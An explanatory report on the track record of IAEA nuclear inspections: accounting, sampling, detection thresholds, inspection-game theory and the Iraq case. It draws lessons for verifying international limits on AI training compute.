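# The track record of international nuclear inspections, and what it implies for verifying limits on AI training

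## What nuclear inspections check, and the limits written into them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body linked to the United Nations, inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that governments are not using them to make weapons. It adopted its first inspection procedures in 1959, for a Japanese research reactor running on Canadian uranium, according to Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020). The IAEA reports that in 2024 it had agreements in force with 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

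Diplomats and scholars have argued for decades over whether these inspections stopped or revealed any bomb programmes. People who want international limits on AI training now ask the same question, because such limits would have to be checked and there is little other experience to learn from. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, and only two major ones in the rest of arms control.

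A modern AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, which means feeding the model huge amounts of data and correcting it slightly each time. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and the largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the processing power a run uses, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. A training restriction limits or bans training above a stated size or capability, or requires approval for it. Baker, for instance, imagines a pact among the leading AI countries under which an independent safety auditor must approve any run above a high compute threshold before it starts.

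Baker finds the nuclear record partly encouraging. The strongest version of IAEA inspection has no known major failure, while its weaker predecessor repeatedly missed secret facilities. But the stronger version's record rests on very few cases, since Baker knows of at most a few serious attempts to cheat the strongest systems, and it would not include failures nobody has discovered. Its value as evidence also depends on what inspectors had the right to look for, which differs considerably between agreements.

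### Why inspectors follow the material

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter isotope and the only one of the two that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants, which today usually use centrifuges, raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. The same type of centrifuge can produce all these grades.

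In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the core absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Some countries reprocess fuel to use the plutonium in power stations, so here too the civilian and military processes are largely the same.

Obtaining either material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker describes design and assembly as relatively simple, and notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. A government that has the drawings, the explosives and the missile still can't make a bomb without some kilograms of the right metal, so inspectors keep accounts of that metal.

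### The treaty and its members

Nuclear inspections began as a condition of sale, because countries that exported reactors and fuel wanted to know that buyers used them peacefully. The IAEA gradually took over the checking. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, made accepting inspections a general duty.

The treaty sets different terms for two groups of members. Five states had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons and have no duty to accept inspectors, but they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All five have voluntarily offered some civilian plants for inspection. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear explosives and agrees to IAEA safeguards, meaning the accounting, measurement, cameras, seals and inspections the agency uses to check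 that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, broke its safeguards agreement and announced that it was leaving. When Harvard's Belfer Center published its survey of the inspection system, the only country without nuclear weapons outside the treaty was South Sudan, a new state.

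### An inspection from declaration to Security Council

Under the standard agreement, a state must send the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material and a design questionnaire for each plant before inspections can begin. Inspectors compare the questionnaire with the building, agree with the state on accounting zones inside it, and choose where to measure what goes in and out. For two decades, a state had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it, according to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, so construction could go on for years without any notice. In 1992 the agency's governing board approved a stricter rule requiring states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

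Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material and periodically takes inventory. Opening stock plus receipts and production, minus shipments and losses, gives the amount that should be there. The gap between that figure and what the operator finds is called "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the gap is rarely zero, because some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement is slightly off. The inspectors have to judge whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain.

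Inspectors also compare a facility's records with the nuclear material it holds. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, hold radiation detectors to them and take samples for laboratory analysis. Spent fuel glows blue under water, and inspectors can photograph the glow without touching the fuel. They have to allow for crude fraud, such as an empty dummy fuel rod, and for subtle fraud, where someone has removed a small fraction of the material from each of many items, which takes far more precise measurement to find. Deciding how many items to test is a statistical sampling problem.

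Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera over a storage pond shows whether anyone has lifted fuel out. Together they provide what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where everything has been. If the record breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again, and they may never learn what happened during the gap.

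The rules give the state considerable protection. It normally gets 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. The state can refuse individual inspectors. During routine inspections, inspectors may enter only agreed "strategic points", and the agency may spend no more than 50 person-days a year on routine inspections at a reactor.

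Inspectors look for anomalies, such as a broken seal, a gap in camera footage or a shortfall in the accounts, and ask the state to explain them. The procedure was not designed to catch violations as they happen. If the explanation does not satisfy the inspectors, the agency can call for a special inspection, which may go beyond the routine sites and even to places the state never declared. But the agency must first consult the state, and it can enter the additional places only with the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors, the committee of member governments that oversees the agency, can demand that it act without delay but cannot force entry. The agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea in February 1993, and North Korea refused.

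The Director General takes unresolved cases to the Board, which can act without proof of a bomb if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown". Carlson and colleagues think that phrase is especially important, because inspectors could probably never prove where missing plutonium had gone. The Board can then call on the state to fix the problem and report the state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. The agency itself does not enforce anything. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, also separates detection from enforcement, defining effectiveness as the ability to detect a violation, regardless of what governments do about it. The record of inspections has to be judged on both, because governments can let a violation stand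 even after inspectors find it.

### Three kinds of agreement

These steps look much alike from one country to the next. The legal basis determines how much of the country they reach.

| Legal basis | What the state must declare | Where inspectors may go | What they may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility-specific safeguards (1960s onwards; still in use in India, Israel and Pakistan) | Only the plants, equipment and material that the agreement lists, and nuclear material made with them | To the listed items | The listed items stayed in peaceful use. The rest of the country is outside the conclusion |
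| Comprehensive safeguards agreement (model text of 1971; the duty of NPT members without nuclear weapons) | All nuclear material in peaceful use, and the design of every nuclear facility | Routinely, to agreed points in declared facilities. Elsewhere by special inspection, after consultation | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol (1997 onwards; voluntary, added to an existing agreement) | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the making and export of key equipment, and other buildings on nuclear sites | Also to those places, and to others the agency names for taking environmental samples | With a comprehensive agreement, and after a full evaluation: all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use |

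The IAEA does not draw the conclusion in the bottom row about every state, though most people imagine it does. According to agency figures reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), 182 states had comprehensive agreements in 2024, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for only 75 states. For another 61, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still looking for undeclared activity.

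Readers of the agency's older reports could easily miss the distinction, because until 2003 it issued one general statement for all types of agreement. In its 1986 statement, the agency considered it reasonable to conclude that material under safeguards had remained in peaceful activities, but drew no conclusion about material outside safeguards.

Even under the Additional Protocol, inspectors cannot go wherever they like. They may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify everything the state reports under it, and the state can ask for managed access, which lets it hide commercial secrets or sensitive designs as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. States with very little nuclear material could sign a separate protocol that suspended most of the comprehensive agreement, including inspections. The Board conceded in 2005 that this was a weakness and tightened the terms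 for new signatories.

### How much, how soon, how surely

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the agency uses a threshold called a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of a state making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in processing. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts, and sets a target for how soon inspectors should notice that material is missing.

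| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
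| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Under the figures in the top two rows, inspections would not ensure timely warning. A state that had everything else ready could remove plutonium metal just after one inspection and finish shaping it well before the next. The conversion times assume a worst case, with secret workshops already built and tested, and they leave out final assembly. Still, the Belfer Center survey acknowledges that where a country has centrifuges or separated plutonium, timely detection will always be very difficult and perhaps impossible.

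The IAEA also plans its sampling around a target chance of detection, commonly 20, 50 or 90%, with 90% used for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. At that level, if a significant quantity were missing, inspectors would have a 90% chance of picking at least one tampered item. They must then recognise it as tampered, so the real chance of detection can be lower. An advisory group proposed these figures in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, and the agency accepted them only as such, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a study from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington.

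At some plants the agency cannot reach the target by accounting alone. Carlson and his co-authors, who have long experience in and around the system, acknowledge that a large reprocessing plant handles so much plutonium that accounting cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year. Inspectors there must also rely on cameras, seals and constant monitoring. NPPP (2014), a non-proliferation project at the University of Texas, went further and seriously doubted that the agency could meet its goal even at the relatively few fuel plants then in existence.

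Critics also say that the thresholds are too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with its own weapons physicists, argued in 1994 that a competent state could build a bomb with far less material than the IAEA acknowledged. The NRDC report that followed reproduces a Wall Street Journal story from that week. According to the headline, the agency admitted that its plutonium figure was too high. The critics wanted to cut the quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg.

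The critics have the stronger case on the physics, because a threshold based on a crude first design is too high for a state with good engineers, who can build a weapon with less material. The agency kept its numbers, understandably. If a large plant's accounts cannot reliably show a loss of 8 kg, lowering the limit to 1 kg would mostly increase the number of plants that fail. But keeping the higher limit makes "no significant quantity missing" a weaker assurance than it sounds.

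### Four ways to get a bomb under inspection

A government that has accepted inspectors but still wants a nuclear weapon can commit four kinds of violation, and the agreements address some much better than others.

Diversion is taking material out of a declared, inspected plant. A related violation is misuse, such as secretly putting undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. The drafters of facility-specific and comprehensive agreements were mainly concerned with this kind of cheating, and nearly every procedure described so far is meant to catch it.

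An undeclared facility is a site with nuclear material or activity that the state had a duty to report and did not. Few sites count as undeclared under facility-specific safeguards, because a state may lawfully run other plants that inspectors never see. A comprehensive agreement makes such a site a violation, but for twenty years inspectors had almost no means of looking for one. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, governments wrote the Additional Protocol to help inspectors find undeclared sites.

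None of the three agreements is aimed at weapon design work that uses no nuclear material, such as testing explosive lenses, simulating implosions and machining dummy cores. The NPT forbids making a weapon but applies safeguards only to nuclear material, and physicists working with conventional explosives and a computer have none to account for. Carlson and colleagues suppose that the negotiators wrote the safeguards article around what inspectors could verify at the time. When the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran introduced checks on weaponisation, the Belfer Center listed them among the agency's newest missions.

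In a breakout, a state expels or ignores the inspectors and openly uses its declared material and plants to build a bomb as fast as it can. This is usually easy to detect, since expelling inspectors is itself a warning. The time the state then needs matters more, and it depends on how much enriched uranium or plutonium the state has already lawfully accumulated. None of the three agreements limits that amount. The NPT also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice.

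A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement can also lawfully take material out of inspection, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses. For example, it could withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine, under an arrangement with the IAEA. No state had done so by 2020.

### Why the negotiators left secret sites alone

When the United States, Britain and Canada first called for safeguards in November 1945, they warned that no such system could by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression". *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four months later, an American expert panel advised that inspectors would not be enough if national governments went on developing atomic energy as they pleased. The panel's ideas contributed to a plan for international control, but the plan failed, leaving only inspection of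 national programmes.

A committee of nearly 50 states met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971 to write the model comprehensive agreement. Its second paragraph gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, whether or not the state has declared it. But the procedures in the rest of the agreement deal mainly with declared plants. The NPT itself encouraged this focus through its provisions on using instruments at "certain strategic points" and on keeping safeguards from hampering economic development.

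Carlson and colleagues explain the reasoning at the time. The IAEA believed that its inspectors could not detect a wholly separate secret programme with the methods they had. Commercial satellite pictures and the analysis of microscopic particles came later. One contemporary also called the idea of "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" universally unacceptable, and added that nobody had proposed it. Governments also had spies and satellites, and a government that spotted something suspicious was expected to tell the IAEA, whose inspectors would then go and look.

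The gap seemed smaller than it was because the agency assumed that a secret programme would eventually draw fuel from the declared one or feed material back into it, causing an anomaly in the accounts. This was a reasonable assumption for a poor country with a single research reactor and no uranium of its own, but a bad one for a rich country that could build a second supply chain, starting with uranium ore.

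Other governments were an even less reliable source of information. The agreement did not oblige them to share intelligence, and a government might prefer to protect a source or an ally. The agency had always had the power to carry out special inspections, but it needed to know which building to ask for. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) that checking known materials and sites dealt with only part of the proliferation problem, "and probably not the most important part".

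## When inspection should deter cheating: the theory

Inspections can deter a government from starting a bomb programme if it expects inspectors to find it. The model agreement of 1971 aims both to detect diversion in time and to provide "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection", as quoted by NPEC. The risk needed to deter a government depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

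Game theorists took up the problem in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). In an inspection game, one player has accepted a legal duty but may gain by breaking it, and the other player checks whether it complies. Ideally, the inspection plan leads the first player to obey, according to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996).

### How likely detection has to be

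Suppose a state gains B if it cheats and inspectors don't catch it in time, loses C if they do, and gets zero if it keeps the agreement. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)B − pC on average. This is negative when p is greater than B/(B + C), so a calculating government would then keep the agreement.

| Gain from undetected cheating (B) | Loss if caught in time (C) | Detection must be likelier than |
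|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |

Even poor inspectors deter cheating if the penalty is heavy, but excellent ones may not if it is light. In the bottom row, a 90% chance of detection, the IAEA's planning target for separated plutonium, is slightly too low to deter cheating.

The p in the formula is also smaller than the figure inspectors usually quote. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a general treatment of such games, separates the chance that an inspector looks from the chance that an inspector who looks will notice a violation. For arms control, one should multiply these by a third number, the chance that other governments respond. If inspectors detect 95% of violations and governments respond to half of those, the violator faces a 47.5% risk, which is too low to deter cheating when B and C are equal.

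Timing also matters, because a state that can predict visits can cheat between them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and a state that counts the visits and may divert some material in several periods until it has enough for a bomb. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random plan, the state behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. After the last one, it can cheat without risking inspection, so a government should never know that the year's inspections have run out.

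In slides for an IAEA conference, Krieger and co-authors call safeguards effective if complying is the state's best strategy. Unlike the Nuclear Threat Initiative's definition, theirs takes into account the response to cheating.

A chance of detection high enough to deter cheating in theory can still leave the other side badly exposed if a country cheats anyway. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI development, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make secret work no better than cooperation, but a country that went ahead would still succeed 68% of the time. Detection at that level deters only governments that make this calculation and conclude that cheating offers no advantage.

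### After detection

Fred Iklé, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, worried about C before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. His *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) examined whether the risk of detection deters anyone who does not also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. He brought the argument to a wider audience in a January 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

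The debate at the time was mostly about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé thought this neglected the response to a violation, because detection will not deter a government "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget violations. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect another policy it cared about more.

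His most useful distinction is between restorative and punitive military responses. A restorative response puts things back as they would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming the tests that the other side has secretly resumed. Iklé summed up how this looks to the cheater as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, C is then zero and the threshold is 100%, so nothing short of certain detection deters cheating. A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off than before the agreement, but the country that carries it out must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. The cheater knows this and may bet that the other side will not punish the violation.

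Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had built much of what was missing in Iklé's time, including permanent bodies for handling complaints and a role for the Security Council as the last resort. But most of the agreements were now multilateral, and a violation might threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq. Iklé had also said that the public must see evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial. By 2001, according to Roberts, many American allies distrusted American evidence, although some probably found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in sanctions. C therefore varies between violators, and nobody fixes it in advance.

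### Counting items and measuring liquids

Inspectors have more control over p, at least where a plant keeps its material in separate items. Suppose a store has 1,000 sealed containers, and the operator has emptied ten of them and filled them with something else. If inspectors choose 259 at random, each false container has about a 74% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.74 to the tenth power, or 5%. Inspectors who check about a quarter of the store therefore have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false container.

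Lower targets require far fewer checks. About 67 give a 50% chance of detection, which is roughly the probability the formula gives when B and C are equal. But the number of checks rises with the size of the store, because a bomb needs the same amount of material whether it comes from a small stock or a large one. With ten false containers among 10,000, inspectors would have to open nearly 2,600 for the same 95% chance.

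If the operator instead takes a tenth as much from each of 100 containers, about 30 checks will almost certainly include at least one of them, but inspectors will need a more precise measurement to detect the loss.

This method fails where the material is a liquid or a powder. A large reprocessing plant takes in about 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, so the plant handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

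*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, would have to go missing from such a plant before the accounts alone revealed the loss with 95% probability. This assumes that inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of cases. The amount is about three times the measurement error because inspectors need two margins. They must set the alarm high enough that ordinary error rarely triggers it, and a real loss must be large enough to trigger it even when errors hide part of the loss. If the errors follow a bell curve, the loss of a single significant quantity would trigger this alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

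A more sensitive alarm would detect more diversion but also produce more false alarms against honest operators. Kuperman and his co-authors warn that operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the system off. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less to gain by complying. With a 6% chance of detection, a 5% chance of a false alarm and no other checks, the penalty would have to be more than 80 times the gain from cheating to make compliance the better choice.

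More frequent inventories would help, because the error grows with the amount of plutonium processed between them. About 150 kg of plutonium passes through the plant in a week, and 1% of that is only 1.5 kg. Marvin Miller of MIT showed in 1990 that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. But an inventory of a large plant takes about a week. NPEC's study concludes that a state with such a plant could take a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month without detection, "absent an informer".

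### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspectors could raise p by visiting more places with less notice, but governments usually resist. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026), seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so confidence in the ban required visits, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

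*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops a general theory of this conflict. In its model, one state can arm in secret. The other watches and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. A deal in which the first state stays unarmed in return for better terms would save both states money and reduce the danger they face.

The deal must allow enough monitoring to reach the deterrence threshold, where cheating is no longer worthwhile. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned, for instance by bombing sites its inspectors have mapped. If deterrence requires more openness than is safe for the watched state, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one.

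Without the second condition, the two states in the model always reach a deal, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat or how slow the response. This partly answers Iklé, who assumed that a cheater loses nothing if things merely return to how they were. If the agreement was worth having, the cheater is penalized by losing its benefits when it collapses, and the size of that penalty depends on how much the state was gaining from it.

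Coe and Vaynman test the theory against archival evidence. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because a battleship under construction was hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. In 1987 it and the Soviet Union agreed on narrower access, and the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

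The private memoranda are good evidence that officials had this fear, but weaker evidence that the fear explains why arms control is rare in general. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. Their figure of almost 40% is the share of world military spending over two centuries that went into the arms races they studied, not the share that better-designed inspections could have prevented.

The theory does fit one odd feature of nuclear safeguards, which is that they track material closely but neglect weapon design. Uranium and plutonium come from a few large plants that often hold no other military secrets. Checking for design work could mean searching many military bases for small experiments that look like ordinary explosives tests. Coe and Vaynman also think a neutral inspectorate can ease the conflict if it reports only whether a state is complying, provided both sides trust it to report cheating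 and keep out spies.

### Which technologies allow inspection

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point to two properties that make this conflict worse for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on the technology's physical appearance, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access. The second is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy, because wider use means inspectors will see more unrelated secrets.

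| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or on restricted visits |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel plants, chemical weapons: agreement possible, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites: almost no agreements |

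Nuclear technology is in the lower left. The same plants can serve power stations and bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks, ships or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials objected that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA might spy on their nuclear industry. They were worried about trade secrets, and raised no concern about the rest of their defences. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

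As the technologies changed, limits became easier to agree on for missiles and harder for satellites. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections. By the 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. This made them easier to tell apart, so the superpowers could agree on limits without on-site inspections. Satellites took on so many overlapping military and civilian jobs in the 1970s that three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

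The pattern is suggestive, but the groups are small and Vaynman and Volpe sorted the cases themselves. They found 29 cases, only two of which are in the most favourable group. Of the six cases in the same group as nuclear technology, three never produced an agreement. The least favourable group has five cases and only one treaty, the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into this group. They deliberately set politics aside, so their theory describes which obstacles negotiators will meet but cannot predict whether governments will want a treaty enough to overcome them.

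### A simulated race between hiding and finding

All these arguments treat the difficulty of detection as fixed at a given moment. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) simulates what happens when it changes. Concealment technology, which includes AI design help and 3D printing, starts at a score of 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection technology starts at 50 and improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis. The gap between the two scores determines the chance of detection, which never drops below 10%.

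In the model, states start secret weapons programmes at an average rate of one every twenty years, an estimate based partly on four programmes uncovered since 1991, two of which began before then. In the "opportunistic" version, the rate rises to as much as four times that once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

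| Time for concealment technology to double at first | Two modest detection upgrades | Three large, early upgrades | Modest upgrades, opportunistic states | Large upgrades, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection helps a lot against slow or moderate growth. It makes little difference against the fastest growth, where Allison and Herzog would turn to controlling the enabling technology itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

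The paper presents the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a prediction, which is wise because the results depend almost entirely on the assumptions. Detection is almost certain at the starting scores. Under the ordinary settings, it is still about 98% when concealment trails by ten points, but about 12% when concealment leads by ten. The result therefore depends mainly on the year in which concealment overtakes detection, and no one has measured the scores that determine it. The 33% in the bottom row is also close to the most the model can produce with a fixed rate of attempts, since concealment overtakes detection after about a year and nine in ten attempts then go undetected. The model also leaves out C, so although states become bolder as detection weakens, a harsher response to the programmes that inspectors do find would not change the results.

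### The missing values

Nobody knows the real probability of detection, p, for a whole country. The IAEA can calculate the chance of picking a false container from a declared store, but not the chance of finding a workshop it doesn't suspect exists. Nor can p be estimated from past discoveries, because nobody knows how many programmes escaped detection.

B is a judgement about survival, prestige and power. A government that expects an invasion may value a bomb so highly that no plausible penalty makes the threshold achievable. C depends on what other governments decide later, perhaps under new leaders who need the violator's help with something else.

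Deterrence depends on the leader's own estimate of these values, which may be badly wrong. A leader who trusts his security service may think a site is hidden when a foreign satellite has already photographed it. Another may give up a programme for fear of inspectors who would have missed it. The leader may also bear little of C himself if sanctions fall mainly on the population.

Even a perfect record of compliance would not establish the values, because a state that never cheats may have feared detection or may never have wanted a bomb, and inspectors would record the same findings in both cases. Comparisons between treaty members and other states give only indirect evidence.

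## Iraq: the programme inspectors missed and the disarmament they confirmed

Outsiders can rarely check whether nuclear inspectors were right about a country. Iraq is an exception because foreign teams searched it after it lost wars in 1991 and 2003. In 1991 they uncovered a large bomb programme that routine inspections had missed for a decade. After 2003 they found no nuclear programme, which agreed with what inspectors had reported shortly before the invasion.

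### A quarter of Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Leslie Thorne (1992), a former safeguards official who led one of the later search teams, writes that these facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq had declared no nuclear material in the rest, so the inspectors had no routine right to enter it. Nobody gave them evidence that might have justified a special inspection.

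In some of the other buildings, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, mainly by electromagnetic separation. In this method, a machine fires a beam of electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology. David Albright, who took part in the inspections, writes in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that the method appealed to Iraq because the country could build the prototypes itself and the main equipment was not on any export control list.

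By 1990 the programme had spread well beyond Tuwaitha. Iraq was installing separators at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a copy of that plant about 200 km away at Ash Sharqat. Another group, at Rashdiya on the edge of Baghdad, was testing centrifuges using secret designs from German engineers. Albright counts at least five enrichment methods and puts the cost at more than $1 billion. He estimates that if there had been no war and the plants had worked, Iraq would have had enough uranium for its first bomb by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century.

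The IAEA had assumed that any secret programme would overlap with the declared one. Iraq's did, but only on a tiny scale. Iraqi scientists put home-made uranium fuel into a declared reactor and separated 2.7 grams of plutonium from it, about a three-thousandth of a significant quantity. Inspectors missed this violation, although it happened at a plant they inspected. Otherwise the accounts at Tuwaitha were in order, because the enrichment work used natural uranium that Iraq had imported or extracted from phosphate.

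The agency did know about much of that uranium. In 1981 and 1982 Iraq reported receiving about 424 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Portugal and Niger, according to the IAEA's 1997 report to the Security Council, *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique*. Iraq did not report another 139 tonnes from Niger or 24 tonnes of uranium dioxide from Brazil. Both of its working reactors ran on imported enriched fuel, so even the reported amount was far more than they needed. But Iraq planned to build nuclear power stations, which gave it an innocent reason to stockpile uranium.

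Foreign intelligence services didn't know much more. Thorne recalls years of speculation in the press but no hard information. The national sources that briefed the first inspection team in 1991 pointed it towards a suspected centrifuge programme. The electromagnetic programme, which was further along, came to light only after that team had gone home. West German officials had become suspicious by 1990, and a German company cancelled a second round of training courses for Iraqi engineers.

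Fear of exposure did affect how Iraq ran the programme. Officials from the main secret project, code-named PC-3, told inspectors that they had avoided foreign help because the risk of discovery far outweighed the technical benefit. Iraq also considered building an underground reactor. The cost was already prohibitive, and a foreign firm's warning that intelligence agencies would probably detect it put the Iraqis off further. In both cases they were worried about foreign spies and satellites, not the twice-yearly inspections at Tuwaitha.

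### What the Osirak strike changed

Iraq probably first planned to get plutonium for a bomb from a reactor that inspectors would have visited. In 1976 it bought a 40-megawatt research reactor, Tammuz-1 or Osirak, from France. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Iraq has denied that it meant to make plutonium for weapons there. Albright reports that Iraqi scientists calculated a maximum output of 2 kg of plutonium a year, while unofficial French estimates were about double that and Israeli estimates were about four times the Iraqi figure. A significant quantity would therefore have taken four years to produce on the Iraqi figure and one year on the Israeli figure.

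People still disagree over whether the strike slowed the bomb programme or drove it. The strike did set back the plutonium route. Talks with France about rebuilding Osirak broke down, and Iraq began designing its own reactor in 1984 or 1985. It let that project lapse in 1988 for lack of resources, as the IAEA reported in *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). Enrichment was also slow, and when the Gulf War began in January 1991, almost ten years after the strike, Iraq had made no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

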